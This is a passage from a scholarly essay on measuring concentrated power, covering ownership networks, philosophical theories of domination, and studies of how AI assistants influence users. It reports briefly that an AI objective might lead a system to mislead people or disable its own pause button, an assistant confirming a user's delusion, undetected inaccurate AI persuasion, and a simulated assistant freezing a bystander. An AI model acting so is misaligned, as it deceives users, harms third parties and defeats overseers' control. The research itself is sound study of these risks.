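The study is most open to challenge on whether shareholders control the companies they own. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge theoretical arguments that financial institutions don't generally buy shares to exert control, but they cite evidence that some do. They reply that the largest shareholders could at least exert control, by voting or in private negotiations. This is a reasonable defence if we count unexercised power, but it doesn't show that these shareholders run the companies from day to day.

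A more serious doubt is whether the core acts as one. Vitali and colleagues call it an economic "super-entity", but they also say that no study had shown or ruled out that it ever acted as a bloc. If 147 companies shared 40% of control equally, they would add 0.001 to H if they were independent, but 0.16 if they acted as one. An ownership network shows who could coordinate most easily, but we need other evidence to know whether they do.

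*Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) describes the three big asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and the sovereign wealth funds of countries such as China and Norway as hubs of corporate control across borders. Coordination matters less if a few firms each hold large stakes themselves. But asset managers mostly invest other people's money, so it is uncertain how much they will use the votes attached to the shares.

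### The AI Power Disparity Index

Ownership is only one route to power over others. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index that would cover many routes and track how AI changes the balance of power between groups. They start from pairs of actors and describe A's power over B by its bases, scope, degree and costs to each side, dimensions they take from Dahl and Harsanyi. They also record A's means, the ways it can use its resources to affect B, such as passing a law or funding research. They account for domain by counting the actors A has power over. The four initial groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. From a first, informal reading of the evidence, they think the largest gaps are opening between the technology sector and everyone else.

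Kim and colleagues recommend turning the design into numbers with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups through their contacts, then look for participants those contacts had missed. An opening round would test the general idea. In later rounds, the experts would choose the actors, indicators and data sources, and see a summary of earlier answers before replying again. The process would stop once their answers were stable. Anonymity is especially useful for this subject because an activist may hesitate to openly contradict a well-known professor or an executive whose company funds her work.

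The 2025 paper presents a design and contains no scores. It completes only the first of ten steps that a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out for building an index. Kim and colleagues plan to publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors and a written report. They don't want to reduce the results to one number, because an advantage in resources may not be comparable with an advantage in legal authority. They also don't treat equality as the goal, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to make rules.

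Describing pairs of actors keeps much of the detail that a single index would lose, but the proposal has two weaknesses as a measure of concentration. If "the technology sector" is one actor, the index can't show whether three companies or three thousand hold the power within it. Kim and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the final version could divide the group. Their definition also covers only power exercised in a direction that A wants, so in the withdrawal case the index might record the company's resources but not how completely the town depends on it.

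### Adding up people's own power

Every measure so far adds up power over others. We could instead measure how much each person is able to do, and combine those figures. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) does this to give AI systems a new objective. The system tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, instead of trying to learn what they want.

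A goal in their model is a set of outcomes that someone might wish for. For each possible goal g, the system estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what she knows and expects of others. Her power in bits is

W = log₂ X, where X = sum over g of V(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable results count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. A resident who can reach any one of 10 goals with certainty has an X of 10 and a W of 3.32 bits, the same as her empowerment. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, which lead to four different outcomes in all, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and she has 0 bits.

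Heitzig and Potham combine people's power by adding up 1/X for everyone and having the system keep the sum low. They also apply an exponent slightly above 1 to the sum, which makes the system prefer an even spread of power over time but doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher at a given moment.

This rule specifies how to weigh small losses for many people against large losses for a few. Suppose everyone in a large town has 10 options, all certain, so each person adds 1/10 to the sum. Taking nine options from one resident raises her contribution from 1/10 to 1, an increase of 0.9. Taking one option from another resident raises his from 1/10 to 1/9, an increase of about 0.011. Under this rule, one person losing nine options therefore counts as much as 81 people losing one each, whereas under a plain count of lost options it would count as much as nine people losing one each.

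Heitzig and Potham chose the rule partly to protect a person's last real choice. If someone with two options loses one, her contribution rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person with at least two options contributes 0.5 or less, so giving him more options cannot make up for her loss.

This protection holds only against gains to one other person. If two people go from 2 options to 10, the sum falls by 0.4 for each of them, which more than offsets the 0.5 added by her loss. The general rule adds up 1/X^ξ, and Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1. To protect one resident's last choice against any gains for the other 99, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 100, or 6.64, but then the result would depend almost entirely on the people with the fewest options.

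In a small simulation, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence for the measure of individual power, but the simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test how the system would trade one person's power against another's.

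The only evidence on how the system would divide resources is Heitzig and Potham's theoretical analysis. They expect the system to divide resources equally between two people if each person's power rises in proportion to what she receives. If power rises much faster, so that doubling a person's resources far more than doubles her power, the system may give everything to one of them, even though its rule penalizes inequality.

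The sum also leaves out the power of the AI system itself and of whoever controls it. Heitzig and Potham list a growing gap between people and AI systems as a possible side effect, and note that the system might sometimes mislead people about one another or disable its own pause button. In the withdrawal case, each resident would keep her 3.32 bits as long as the system predicted that the company would leave her options open. Her score would be the same if 50 companies controlled those options, so we would still need to measure concentration among the companies.

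## When do option-based and welfare-based measures disagree?

An index of concentration combines amounts of power, so its result depends on how we measure them. The table compares three ways of measuring power in six simple cases. The column about closing options is option-based, and the other two are welfare-based. We compare B's position with what it would be if A left B alone or, for the child, if other competent adults were raising her.

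| Case | Could A close B's options? | Has A made B worse off? | Could A make B much worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A master who never interferes with his slave | Yes, nearly all | No | Yes |
| A parent raising a child | Yes, nearly all | No | Yes |
| A robber with a gun | Yes, nearly all | Yes | Yes |
| An employer who offers a stranger twice her salary | No | No | No |
| A government that bans a religion nobody wants to join | Yes, one | No | No |
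| A driver who hits a cyclist because her brakes fail | No | Yes | No |

The two columns about what A could do differ only for the banned religion. The column about what A has done differs from both for the master, the parent and the driver. So in these cases, the main disagreement is between measures of what A could do and measures of what A has done. Welfare-based measures can be of either kind.

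### Accidents, unwanted options and offers

If we measured power by the losses people cause, a driver who could not have prevented a crash would still have great power over the cyclist she hit. That result is wrong because people can cause harm without controlling what happens. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) avoids it by counting only the ability to interfere voluntarily in someone's choices as power.

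Storms and diseases also harm people without having power over them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that societies often make such misfortunes much worse. An official who decides which streets get a flood wall has power over the people who live there, even though the flood does the damage. Similarly, a company that changes its users' habits by accident has power over them once it notices the effect and can choose whether to continue it.

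The banned religion is a harder case because the ban closes an option without changing anyone's welfare. Counting the closed option is more defensible than ignoring it, because someone may want to convert next year, and because a government could otherwise lower its measured power by persuading people to stop wanting whatever it forbids. Still, one unwanted option should add very little to the total.

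The employer's offer scores zero in every column, although Dahl's measure would be close to 1 if the stranger is almost certain to accept. As the scores suggest, she does not seem to be at the employer's mercy, since she still has her old job if the offer lapses. But once she has moved house and someone else has taken that job, she is at the employer's mercy, much as the residents are in the withdrawal case.

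Some offers give A a strong hold over B from the start. Vrousalis's *The Capitalist Cage* imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and could easily pull her out, but demands an extortionate price. Compared with leaving her alone, his offer closes none of her options and improves her position. The worst he can do is walk away, which leaves her where she was. The answer in all three columns would again be no, yet she depends on him almost completely. According to a reviewer's summary, Vrousalis's 2023 book *Exploitation as Domination* holds that a relationship can benefit both sides and still involve domination.

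As in the invented cases, comparing the best and worst results that A can bring about avoids the baseline problem. Suppose the woman's welfare is 10 if the man rescues her for nothing and 0 if he leaves her in the pit, so he can change her welfare by 10. If the stranger's present job is worth 6 to her and the new one 9, the employer can change her welfare by only 3.

The robber scores on every measure, but it is less clear who is in his power. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) describes a dilemma about a man who points a gun at someone in a park. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is aiming at, we seem to be measuring interference rather than the ability to interfere. Pettit narrows the first answer by requiring that the ability be more or less ready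 to use and that its holder know about it, so someone who is unaware of a gun in his bag dominates nobody.

Gädeke thinks the robber's power is merely opportunistic, whereas law and custom sustain a slaveholder's power. She reserves "domination" for power with that kind of social backing. A neutral measure can include both kinds of power but should record how long each lasts. Both the robber and the slaveholder can remove nearly all of someone's options tonight, but only the slaveholder will still be able to do so next year.

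### The master who never interferes

Republicans use the kindly master to argue that power matters even when nobody uses it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes and then attacks Pettit's version of republican theory, in which a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in it. Republicans call this freedom non-domination. The slave lacks it because he can do as he likes only while his master lets him.

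Interference that you control does not make you unfree in this sense. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only after a day's notice. She can stop you drinking tonight, but on terms that you set. The master's restraint depends on his will alone. Pettit doesn't think the master's sincere moral conviction would be enough to free the slave, because the master could always act against it. The slave needs an external check, such as a law that others will enforce. Counting options doesn't show this difference, since your friend closes an option too. A measure of domination therefore also has to record who controls the interference.

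Carter and Kramer reply that the probability of interference already captures what matters. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain that the combinations and probabilities in Carter's measure also reflect interference that never happens. A slave who avoids punishment by flattering his master is less free on this measure, because he cannot both stop flattering and keep his other options. A slave whose master is in a good mood is also less free than someone with no master, because the mood may pass.

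The two sides still disagree about a master who is extremely unlikely ever to interfere. Pettit says this master's slave is unfree. Liberal critics answer that such a master is highly unrealistic, and that if he did exist, the slave would have no cause for constant fear and we would have no reason to call the slave unfree. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his life foraging and meditating alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without reducing their freedom. He can therefore agree that the giant has power over them, which is what matters for a measure of power.

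Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede in this reply that whether anyone interferes with a slave becomes a matter of likelihood, and so contingent. Pettit doesn't think this adequately explains why a slave is unfree.

The withdrawal case shows how much the choice of approach can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company will close the 7 options it controls. A resident's expected welfare is then

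0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.75

and the number of options she should expect to lose is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. Her expected welfare is well above the 6 she had before the company came, and it would fall below 6 only if the chance of closure were more than 40%. The danger has nearly disappeared from both figures. The worst case still shows it, because she could lose 7 options and be left with a welfare of 3.

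Carter and Kramer could answer that we should look further ahead. If the chance is 5% every year and the company never reopens an option, there is a 40% chance that it will have closed them within ten years. Her expected welfare in the tenth year is then 5.99, slightly less than before the company arrived. Kramer also argues that the best way to make the abuse of power unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating so much of it, so he and Pettit would often recommend the same policies.

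But expected losses, like Carter's probabilities, mix what the company can do with what it is likely to do. If a new chief executive raised the chance of closure from 5% to 50%, the expected loss would rise tenfold, although the company would have the same options as before. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter, 2008) recognises that liberal and republican definitions might lead to the same judgements either because they identify the same thing or because they identify different things that usually occur together. The example of the new chief executive is evidence that they identify different things.

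Expected losses also don't show concentration. Suppose 100 separate companies each served one resident, and each had an independent 5% chance of closing 7 of that resident's options. The town's expected loss would be 35 options, the same as with a single company. But about five residents would probably lose options, whereas with a single company there is a 95% chance that nobody loses any and a 5% chance that everyone does.

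A report on power should still include the probability that someone will use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes political scientist Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known by everyone to attack only Black children. He is equally able to hurt all the smaller children, so a measure of ability alone would miss how much more the Black children have to fear.

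Lovett and Pettit suggest a way to use probability without relying on A's goodwill. They want protections that would make A unlikely to succeed if A tried to interfere, however unlikely A is to try. Suppose a court would block nine out of ten attempts by the company to close a resident's options. If we assume that the company tries, her expected loss is 0.7 options and her expected welfare is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. Without the court, she would lose 7 options and have a welfare of 3. Assuming an attempt seems the best way to measure unexercised power, because the figures improve when somebody can restrain the company but not when the company only promises to behave.

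### Could any group dominate anyone?

Critics object that worst-case measures show power everywhere. A few determined neighbours could kill almost anybody, so everyone's guaranteed value would be close to the minimum if we calculated it against every possible group. We could not use it to distinguish a town that depends on one company from any other town.

Simpson develops this objection with a story about three masters and a slave. No master can interfere alone, but any two can together. Suppose one is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. Either kind master could ruin the slave's life by changing his mind, because the eager master would join him. The eager master can do nothing until one of the others agrees. If we tested each master separately, holding the others' wishes fixed, we would find that both kind masters have power over the slave and the eager one has none.

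If all three are kind, none of them has power over the slave by the same test, yet he still depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep them happy. Simpson concludes that they dominate him together, and compares him to a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who takes water from a well in a village where everyone has come to reject caste. Only the villagers' convictions protect the Dalit, and Pettit says convictions are not enough.

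Pettit can't easily reply that unorganised groups have no power, because his own theory relies on an unorganised group having it. In his ideal republic, the state protects people from each other, and the people keep the state in check by being ready to resist it. No citizen could overthrow a government alone, just as no single holidaymaker can form the human chain that rescues a swimmer. Simpson argues that if citizens have the power to do this together before they organise, then any group that could attack one of its neighbours has joint power too. If citizens don't have it, nobody can control the state, and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that non-domination is impossible and that our freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue.

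Carter and Shnayderman make a similar argument about single individuals, against Christian List and Laura Valentini's view that a person is unfree if someone else could easily constrain her, however improbable this is. Carter and Shnayderman argue that by this standard nobody is ever free to do anything, because a man taking a nap depends on his wife not stabbing him with a kitchen knife, much as a slave depends on a kindly master. Pettit can answer that the wife would be punished, but they think he still has a problem, because some group could always take over the state that punishes her.

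Lovett and Pettit answer Simpson by denying that every possible group has the abilities he describes. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could overpower her. Two strangers who both wanted to attack her still couldn't do it together unless each knew what the other wanted and they had a plan, such as a place to meet. Asking around for a partner would be risky. Lovett and Pettit call a group "capable" if its members would have this knowledge and a plan as soon as they wanted to act.

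White customers in an early twentieth-century café in the American South could be a capable group. If each knew that the others would help him throw out a Black customer, they dominated that customer even if they let him drink his coffee. Citizens are capable of resisting their government if protesters can count on others to back them. Random pairs of people who live near the park are not capable in this sense, so Lovett and Pettit can say that the people control the state without having to say that every group dominates everyone.

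This answers the general charge well, but it works less well for the case of the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that three people might easily reach an understanding, and that the slave might then have reason to fear them. They explain his fear by the probability that the masters will become a capable group, and deny that the masters dominate him before they become one. Here Lovett and Pettit rely on probability much as Carter and Kramer do.

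We can measure a group's power without deciding exactly when it acquires an ability, by asking how much would have to happen before it could act. The company in the withdrawal case could close 700 options across the town with one decision, whereas hostile neighbours would first have to find each other and agree on a plan. A researcher could count what each actor could do within a day, then within a month and a year.

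The wife with the kitchen knife would still count, and should, because she does have that ability. But she has it over one person, and millions of other people have the same ability over someone close to them. Power that nearly everyone has in similar amounts adds almost nothing to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Simpson's objection therefore damages a theory on which any such power makes people unfree much more than it damages a measure of how concentrated power is.

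### Distinguishing a parent from a robber

The parent and the robber have the same entries in both columns about what A could do. They differ in the column about actual harm, but there the kindly master has the same entry as the parent. Vrousalis draws the distinction he demands between parents and robbers by looking instead at people's reasons for acting. On his definition, A dominates B exactly when A uses power over B in a way that makes B less able, or less willing, to act for reasons unconnected with that power.

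Vrousalis thinks that power like a doctor's isn't domination, because it helps people recognise and act on reasons that don't depend on that power. When things go well, for example, a patient takes her medicine to recover. A traveller, by contrast, hands his purse to a highwayman only because the highwayman might otherwise shoot him. A kindly master still dominates his slave, because the slave can act on his own reasons only with the master's permission.

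The definition can give different answers within a single relationship. When a resident in the withdrawal case books an appointment through the assistant because she is ill, her reason is independent of the company's power. If she also stops criticising the company for fear of losing access to the clinic, her reason for stopping depends on that power.

Part of this test is the factual question of whether B would still do what A wants if A could no longer punish or reward her. Applying the test also requires judging which reasons are good ones, because Vrousalis means the reasons a person ought to recognise, not only those that actually move her. For example, a child may go to the dentist only because her father threatens to take away her telephone, but few people would say that he dominates her as a robber would.

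Other philosophers have tried to separate caring relationships from domination by looking for abuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman proposed counting only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination, partly because republican theories seem to make every caregiver suspect. Costa objects that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by placating him would then not count as dominated. Her objection is convincing, and it applies to any measure that looks only at actual harm. Pettit, by contrast, accepts that even loving parents would dominate their children if no laws restrained them.

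A neutral measure followed by a separate judgement can meet Vrousalis's demand if the measure records enough information. Many republican theories already work in two steps, first identifying a kind of power that also occurs in unobjectionable relationships and then identifying what makes some of it domination, usually a lack of control over the person who holds it. Vrousalis's definition similarly starts with A's power over B and then turns to how the use of that power affects B's reasons.

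For each relationship, a researcher could record what A can do, how long the ability will last, who could stop A, and what B would do if A lost it. A parent can close nearly all of a child's options for years, but courts and relatives can intervene, and the child would probably want much of what the parent provides even if the parent lost this ability. A robber has the same ability for a few minutes, often with nobody to stop him, and his victim would give him nothing if he had no gun. Followers of Pettit could judge both relationships by the available checks, and followers of Vrousalis by the reasons people have for complying. Neither could do this from a guaranteed value alone, because it may be equally low for the child and the victim.

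## Can these measures detect AI-enabled control over users?

Much of such a record would be hard to fill in for an AI assistant. Providers don't publish lists of what they could make their assistants recommend, and people who have relied on an assistant for a year may not know how they would manage without it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of control in real conversations, assistants' answers to test questions, persuasion experiments and simulations. Each kind of evidence is useful for only some measures of power.

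### Automatic authorities

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the title term for automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He describes three ways this can happen. A system can change how well someone's life goes, for example by rejecting her loan application. It can change her options, as when an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity. It can also change her beliefs and desires, as when an assistant selects and summarises the news for her. Welfare-based measures are best at detecting the first, option-based measures the second and behavioural measures the third.

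Automation can also strengthen an existing power. In one of Lazar's examples, software disables a leased car when the driver misses a payment. Before, the lender might have been slow or unreliable in collecting the debt. Carter's measure of freedom would detect this change, because the driver is now much less likely to be able to skip a payment and keep driving.

Power over users may belong to the system or to the company behind it. Software that only applies fixed rules may be just a tool of the people who set it up. But on Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. The last condition makes this doubtful, since a provider can retrain an assistant, rewrite its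 instructions or switch it off. Still, no provider can foresee every answer, so it controls an assistant's general tendencies much better than its individual answers. It seems best to attribute to the provider the effects it could deliberately cause, or could stop once it knew of them.

Lazar also explains why very small effects can matter. In an election between two parties, a million voters might decide independently, each equally likely to choose either party. If an assistant raises every voter's probability of choosing the first party from 50% to 50.1%, Dahl's M is only 0.001 for each voter. But the party can now expect 501,000 votes, and chance typically moves its total by only about 500 either way, so its probability of winning rises from 50% to about 98%, and M for the election result is 0.48. Real elections are less predictable. If other events could easily move the party's share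 by two percentage points, the same change would raise its chance of winning by only about two points.

An experiment on users would be unlikely to detect this push. To have an 80% chance of finding a shift of 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each of two groups, or about eight times the electorate. Checking the assistant's answers for a political slant would be more practical.

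### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which provides Claude. The paper calls a situation disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. This definition raises Lukes's old problem, because researchers must know a person's own values to apply it, and transcripts rarely show them. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower.

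One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. In a typical example, a user suspected that relatives or government agents were following him, and the assistant confirmed it. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, and found that users had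 adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message that the assistant wrote may never return to say so.

The ratings of disempowerment potential come closer to measuring power than the signs of actual harm do. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands her health. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

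Even so, we can't calculate Dahl's M from the study. Many users asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send the assistant's reply word for word, but we don't know what they would have sent without it. Counting the users' options wouldn't detect any power in these conversations, because the assistant left those options open. There is some evidence about how withdrawing the assistant would affect users. In roughly a quarter of the 3,850 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe dependence on it, their other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Guaranteed value, the most a person can secure whatever the other actor does, would be low for users who follow whatever the assistant tells them. The transcripts help to identify these users, but they don't show how much the worst advice would harm them.

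Users' ratings were often misleading. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own, and users often expressed regret in these transcripts. Ratings therefore seem to reveal harm mainly when the user has noticed it. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the study couldn't show how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

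### Testing assistants instead of users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 AI models respond in six kinds of situation where they could support or weaken a person's agency, meaning the capacity to shape one's own future by acting. For each kind, an AI model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users and helped select 500 of them. Another model scored the 25 models' answers, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

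| What the assistant should do | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | Says she will act on the assistant's answer to a major life decision | 39.2% |
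| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |

To check the AI's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI marker's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI marker therefore seems at least as reliable as a typical human marker, but people disagree a good deal about what supports agency.

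No real users took part, so the results can't show how far an assistant changes what people do or how many options they have. The scores may not predict satisfaction either, since an experienced user might prefer an assistant that makes a sensible guess to one that keeps asking questions. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. A high score is some evidence that users are safer from bad advice, for instance if the assistant corrects their mistakes. But a test of the assistant's present behaviour doesn't measure guaranteed value, which depends on the worst the provider could make the assistant do.

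Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A company can therefore greatly change how its assistant treats people by releasing a new version, though the benchmark can't show whether Anthropic intended this change. The newest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, and developers have released others since, so the scores may not describe the assistants people use now.

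### How far AI can change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that directly measured influence on behaviour. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with an AI persuader, talk with a human persuader or chat about something unrelated to politics.

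Compared with the unrelated chat, AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Measured against the human persuaders, the difference corresponds to an M of about 0.17.

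In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. This is useful evidence of power over behaviour because participants gave away real money.

Nobody lost an option in these experiments, so a count of lost options would be 0. In the donation experiment, participants also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, which suggests that a provider could mislead many of them without their noticing. That would lower their guaranteed value, but the experiments didn't measure how much someone would lose by acting on the falsehoods.

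Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, so their results show what a provider could do if it chose to, not what assistants usually do. This is an advantage for measuring unexercised power. They also point out that if both sides in a campaign use the same few AI systems, the suppliers can influence the result by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. Equal access for both sides would not remove this power.

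Two findings suggest that this power is limited. First, most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. Regular conversations might renew the effect, but the experiments didn't test this. Second, much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting the length and speed of replies might therefore reduce a provider's power to persuade, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

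### People who never used the assistant

All the evidence so far concerns users, but an assistant can also affect people who have never used it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so her colleagues can't find anywhere to meet. They studied this kind of effect by simulating a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way, and it learned to help only the user.

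They measured how the bystander's empowerment changed, looking three steps ahead. Their version of the measure depends on what she actually does, while the original depends on the best use she could make of her actions. A bystander who always did the same thing would therefore score zero, even if she could have done many other things.

The researchers generated 400 layouts and trained assistants with two aims. Depending on its aim and abilities, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of layouts. Both extremes occurred with the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it worked out the user's goal and served it, often by freezing her when she came near the user, but in only 27% when it tried to increase the user's empowerment instead. The layouts were the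 same, so the difference came from the assistant's aim.

The baseline matters here as well. Yang and colleagues compare each trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner and the trained assistant leaves her there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free her, even though she has no less power than she would have with no assistant.

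An option count and Dahl's measure would both detect the effect on a frozen bystander, since she can't move when she otherwise would. Her guaranteed value would also fall if moving mattered to her. But a survey of users' satisfaction would miss these effects, as would any of these measures if researchers applied them only to users. The simulation doesn't show how often real assistants harm bystanders, but it does give researchers a reason to apply the measures to people who share an office, a waiting list or a housing market with the users.

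In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant that tried to increase the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. With this assistant, though, the user reached her own goals less often.

### Satisfaction and chosen reliance

Users' approval is the easiest evidence for a provider to collect, but it may be a poor way to detect power. People can approve of something because they have come to depend on it. Three residents in the steering case show how this might happen. All of them follow the assistant's good advice 80% of the time and otherwise take the best option they can find themselves. The first checks the advice and would rarely follow a bad recommendation. The second would follow bad advice as readily as good. The third is as trusting as the second and has also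 forgotten how to search without help.

| | Checks the advice | Trusts the advice | Trusts it and has lost the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of following good advice | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of following advice to take the option worth 1 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Best option she can find alone | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Welfare with good advice | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Welfare with the worst advice | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

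If people judge an assistant by how much better they do with it than without it, the third resident will be the most satisfied. She gains 4 from good advice, while the others gain 1.6. She is also the worst off of the three and would lose the most if the company withdrew the assistant.

The best defence of the provider is that relying on good advice is often sensible, so it shouldn't count as a loss of power. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regard deference as disempowering in itself, and give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS but can still get where she wants to go. They also found no strong tendency for one common training method to make the problem worse. On 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to judge answers neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

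The reply is right that reliance need not harm anyone and can increase a person's power to get what she wants, but the provider can still gain power over her. A navigator with GPS depends on whoever runs the satellites, however good the signal is. Lazar thinks this kind of power needs justification even when its holder uses it well, and that good results can't fully justify it unless the holder also has proper authority and follows fair procedures.

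Satisfaction is also poor evidence that someone really chose to rely on the advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) separates how a person enters a new way of life from how it turns out. Someone may drift into a career that suits her, or deliberately choose one that makes her miserable. Ji argues that an assistant can offer plenty of options while presenting one as the obvious path, leaving the user less able to question it. The paper offers no data, and it would be hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether she had made a big decision in the way Ji values. It is easier to find out whether she would notice bad advice and could manage without the assistant.

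### A test that separates reliance from control

A researcher could do this by changing the advice at random. Suppose some residents of the town agree to take part in a trial that lasts several months, knowing that the assistant will sometimes change without warning. On each occasion, it gives its usual recommendation, a slightly worse one or none at all. The worse recommendations should be harmless and easy to reverse, such as a clinic ten minutes further away. The researcher would then record three results:

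- **How far choices move.** Comparing what people do after different recommendations gives a value for Dahl's M.
- **Whether people notice errors.** The relevant figure is how often they reject the worse recommendations. It is better not to rely on asking them whether the advice seemed right, since people in the persuasion experiments were poor at sensing inaccuracy.
- **What they can still do unaided.** When there is no recommendation, the researcher records how good an option they find and how long it takes.

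All three are necessary to tell the residents in the table apart. The residents would look identical if the researcher only recorded how often they followed good advice. The worse recommendations distinguish the first resident, who usually rejects them, from the other two. The second and third still look the same, because the company can move either one's welfare by 5.6 by changing its advice. Withdrawing the advice distinguishes these two, because the second resident loses 1.6 and the third loses 4.

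The first resident relies on the assistant by choice in a fairly strong sense, because she can detect bad advice and do without it. The company could still lower her welfare from 7.6 to 5.5, so it has some power over her, but much less than it has over the other residents. This result requires us to agree on what each option is worth, but not to decide whether the advice is good for her.

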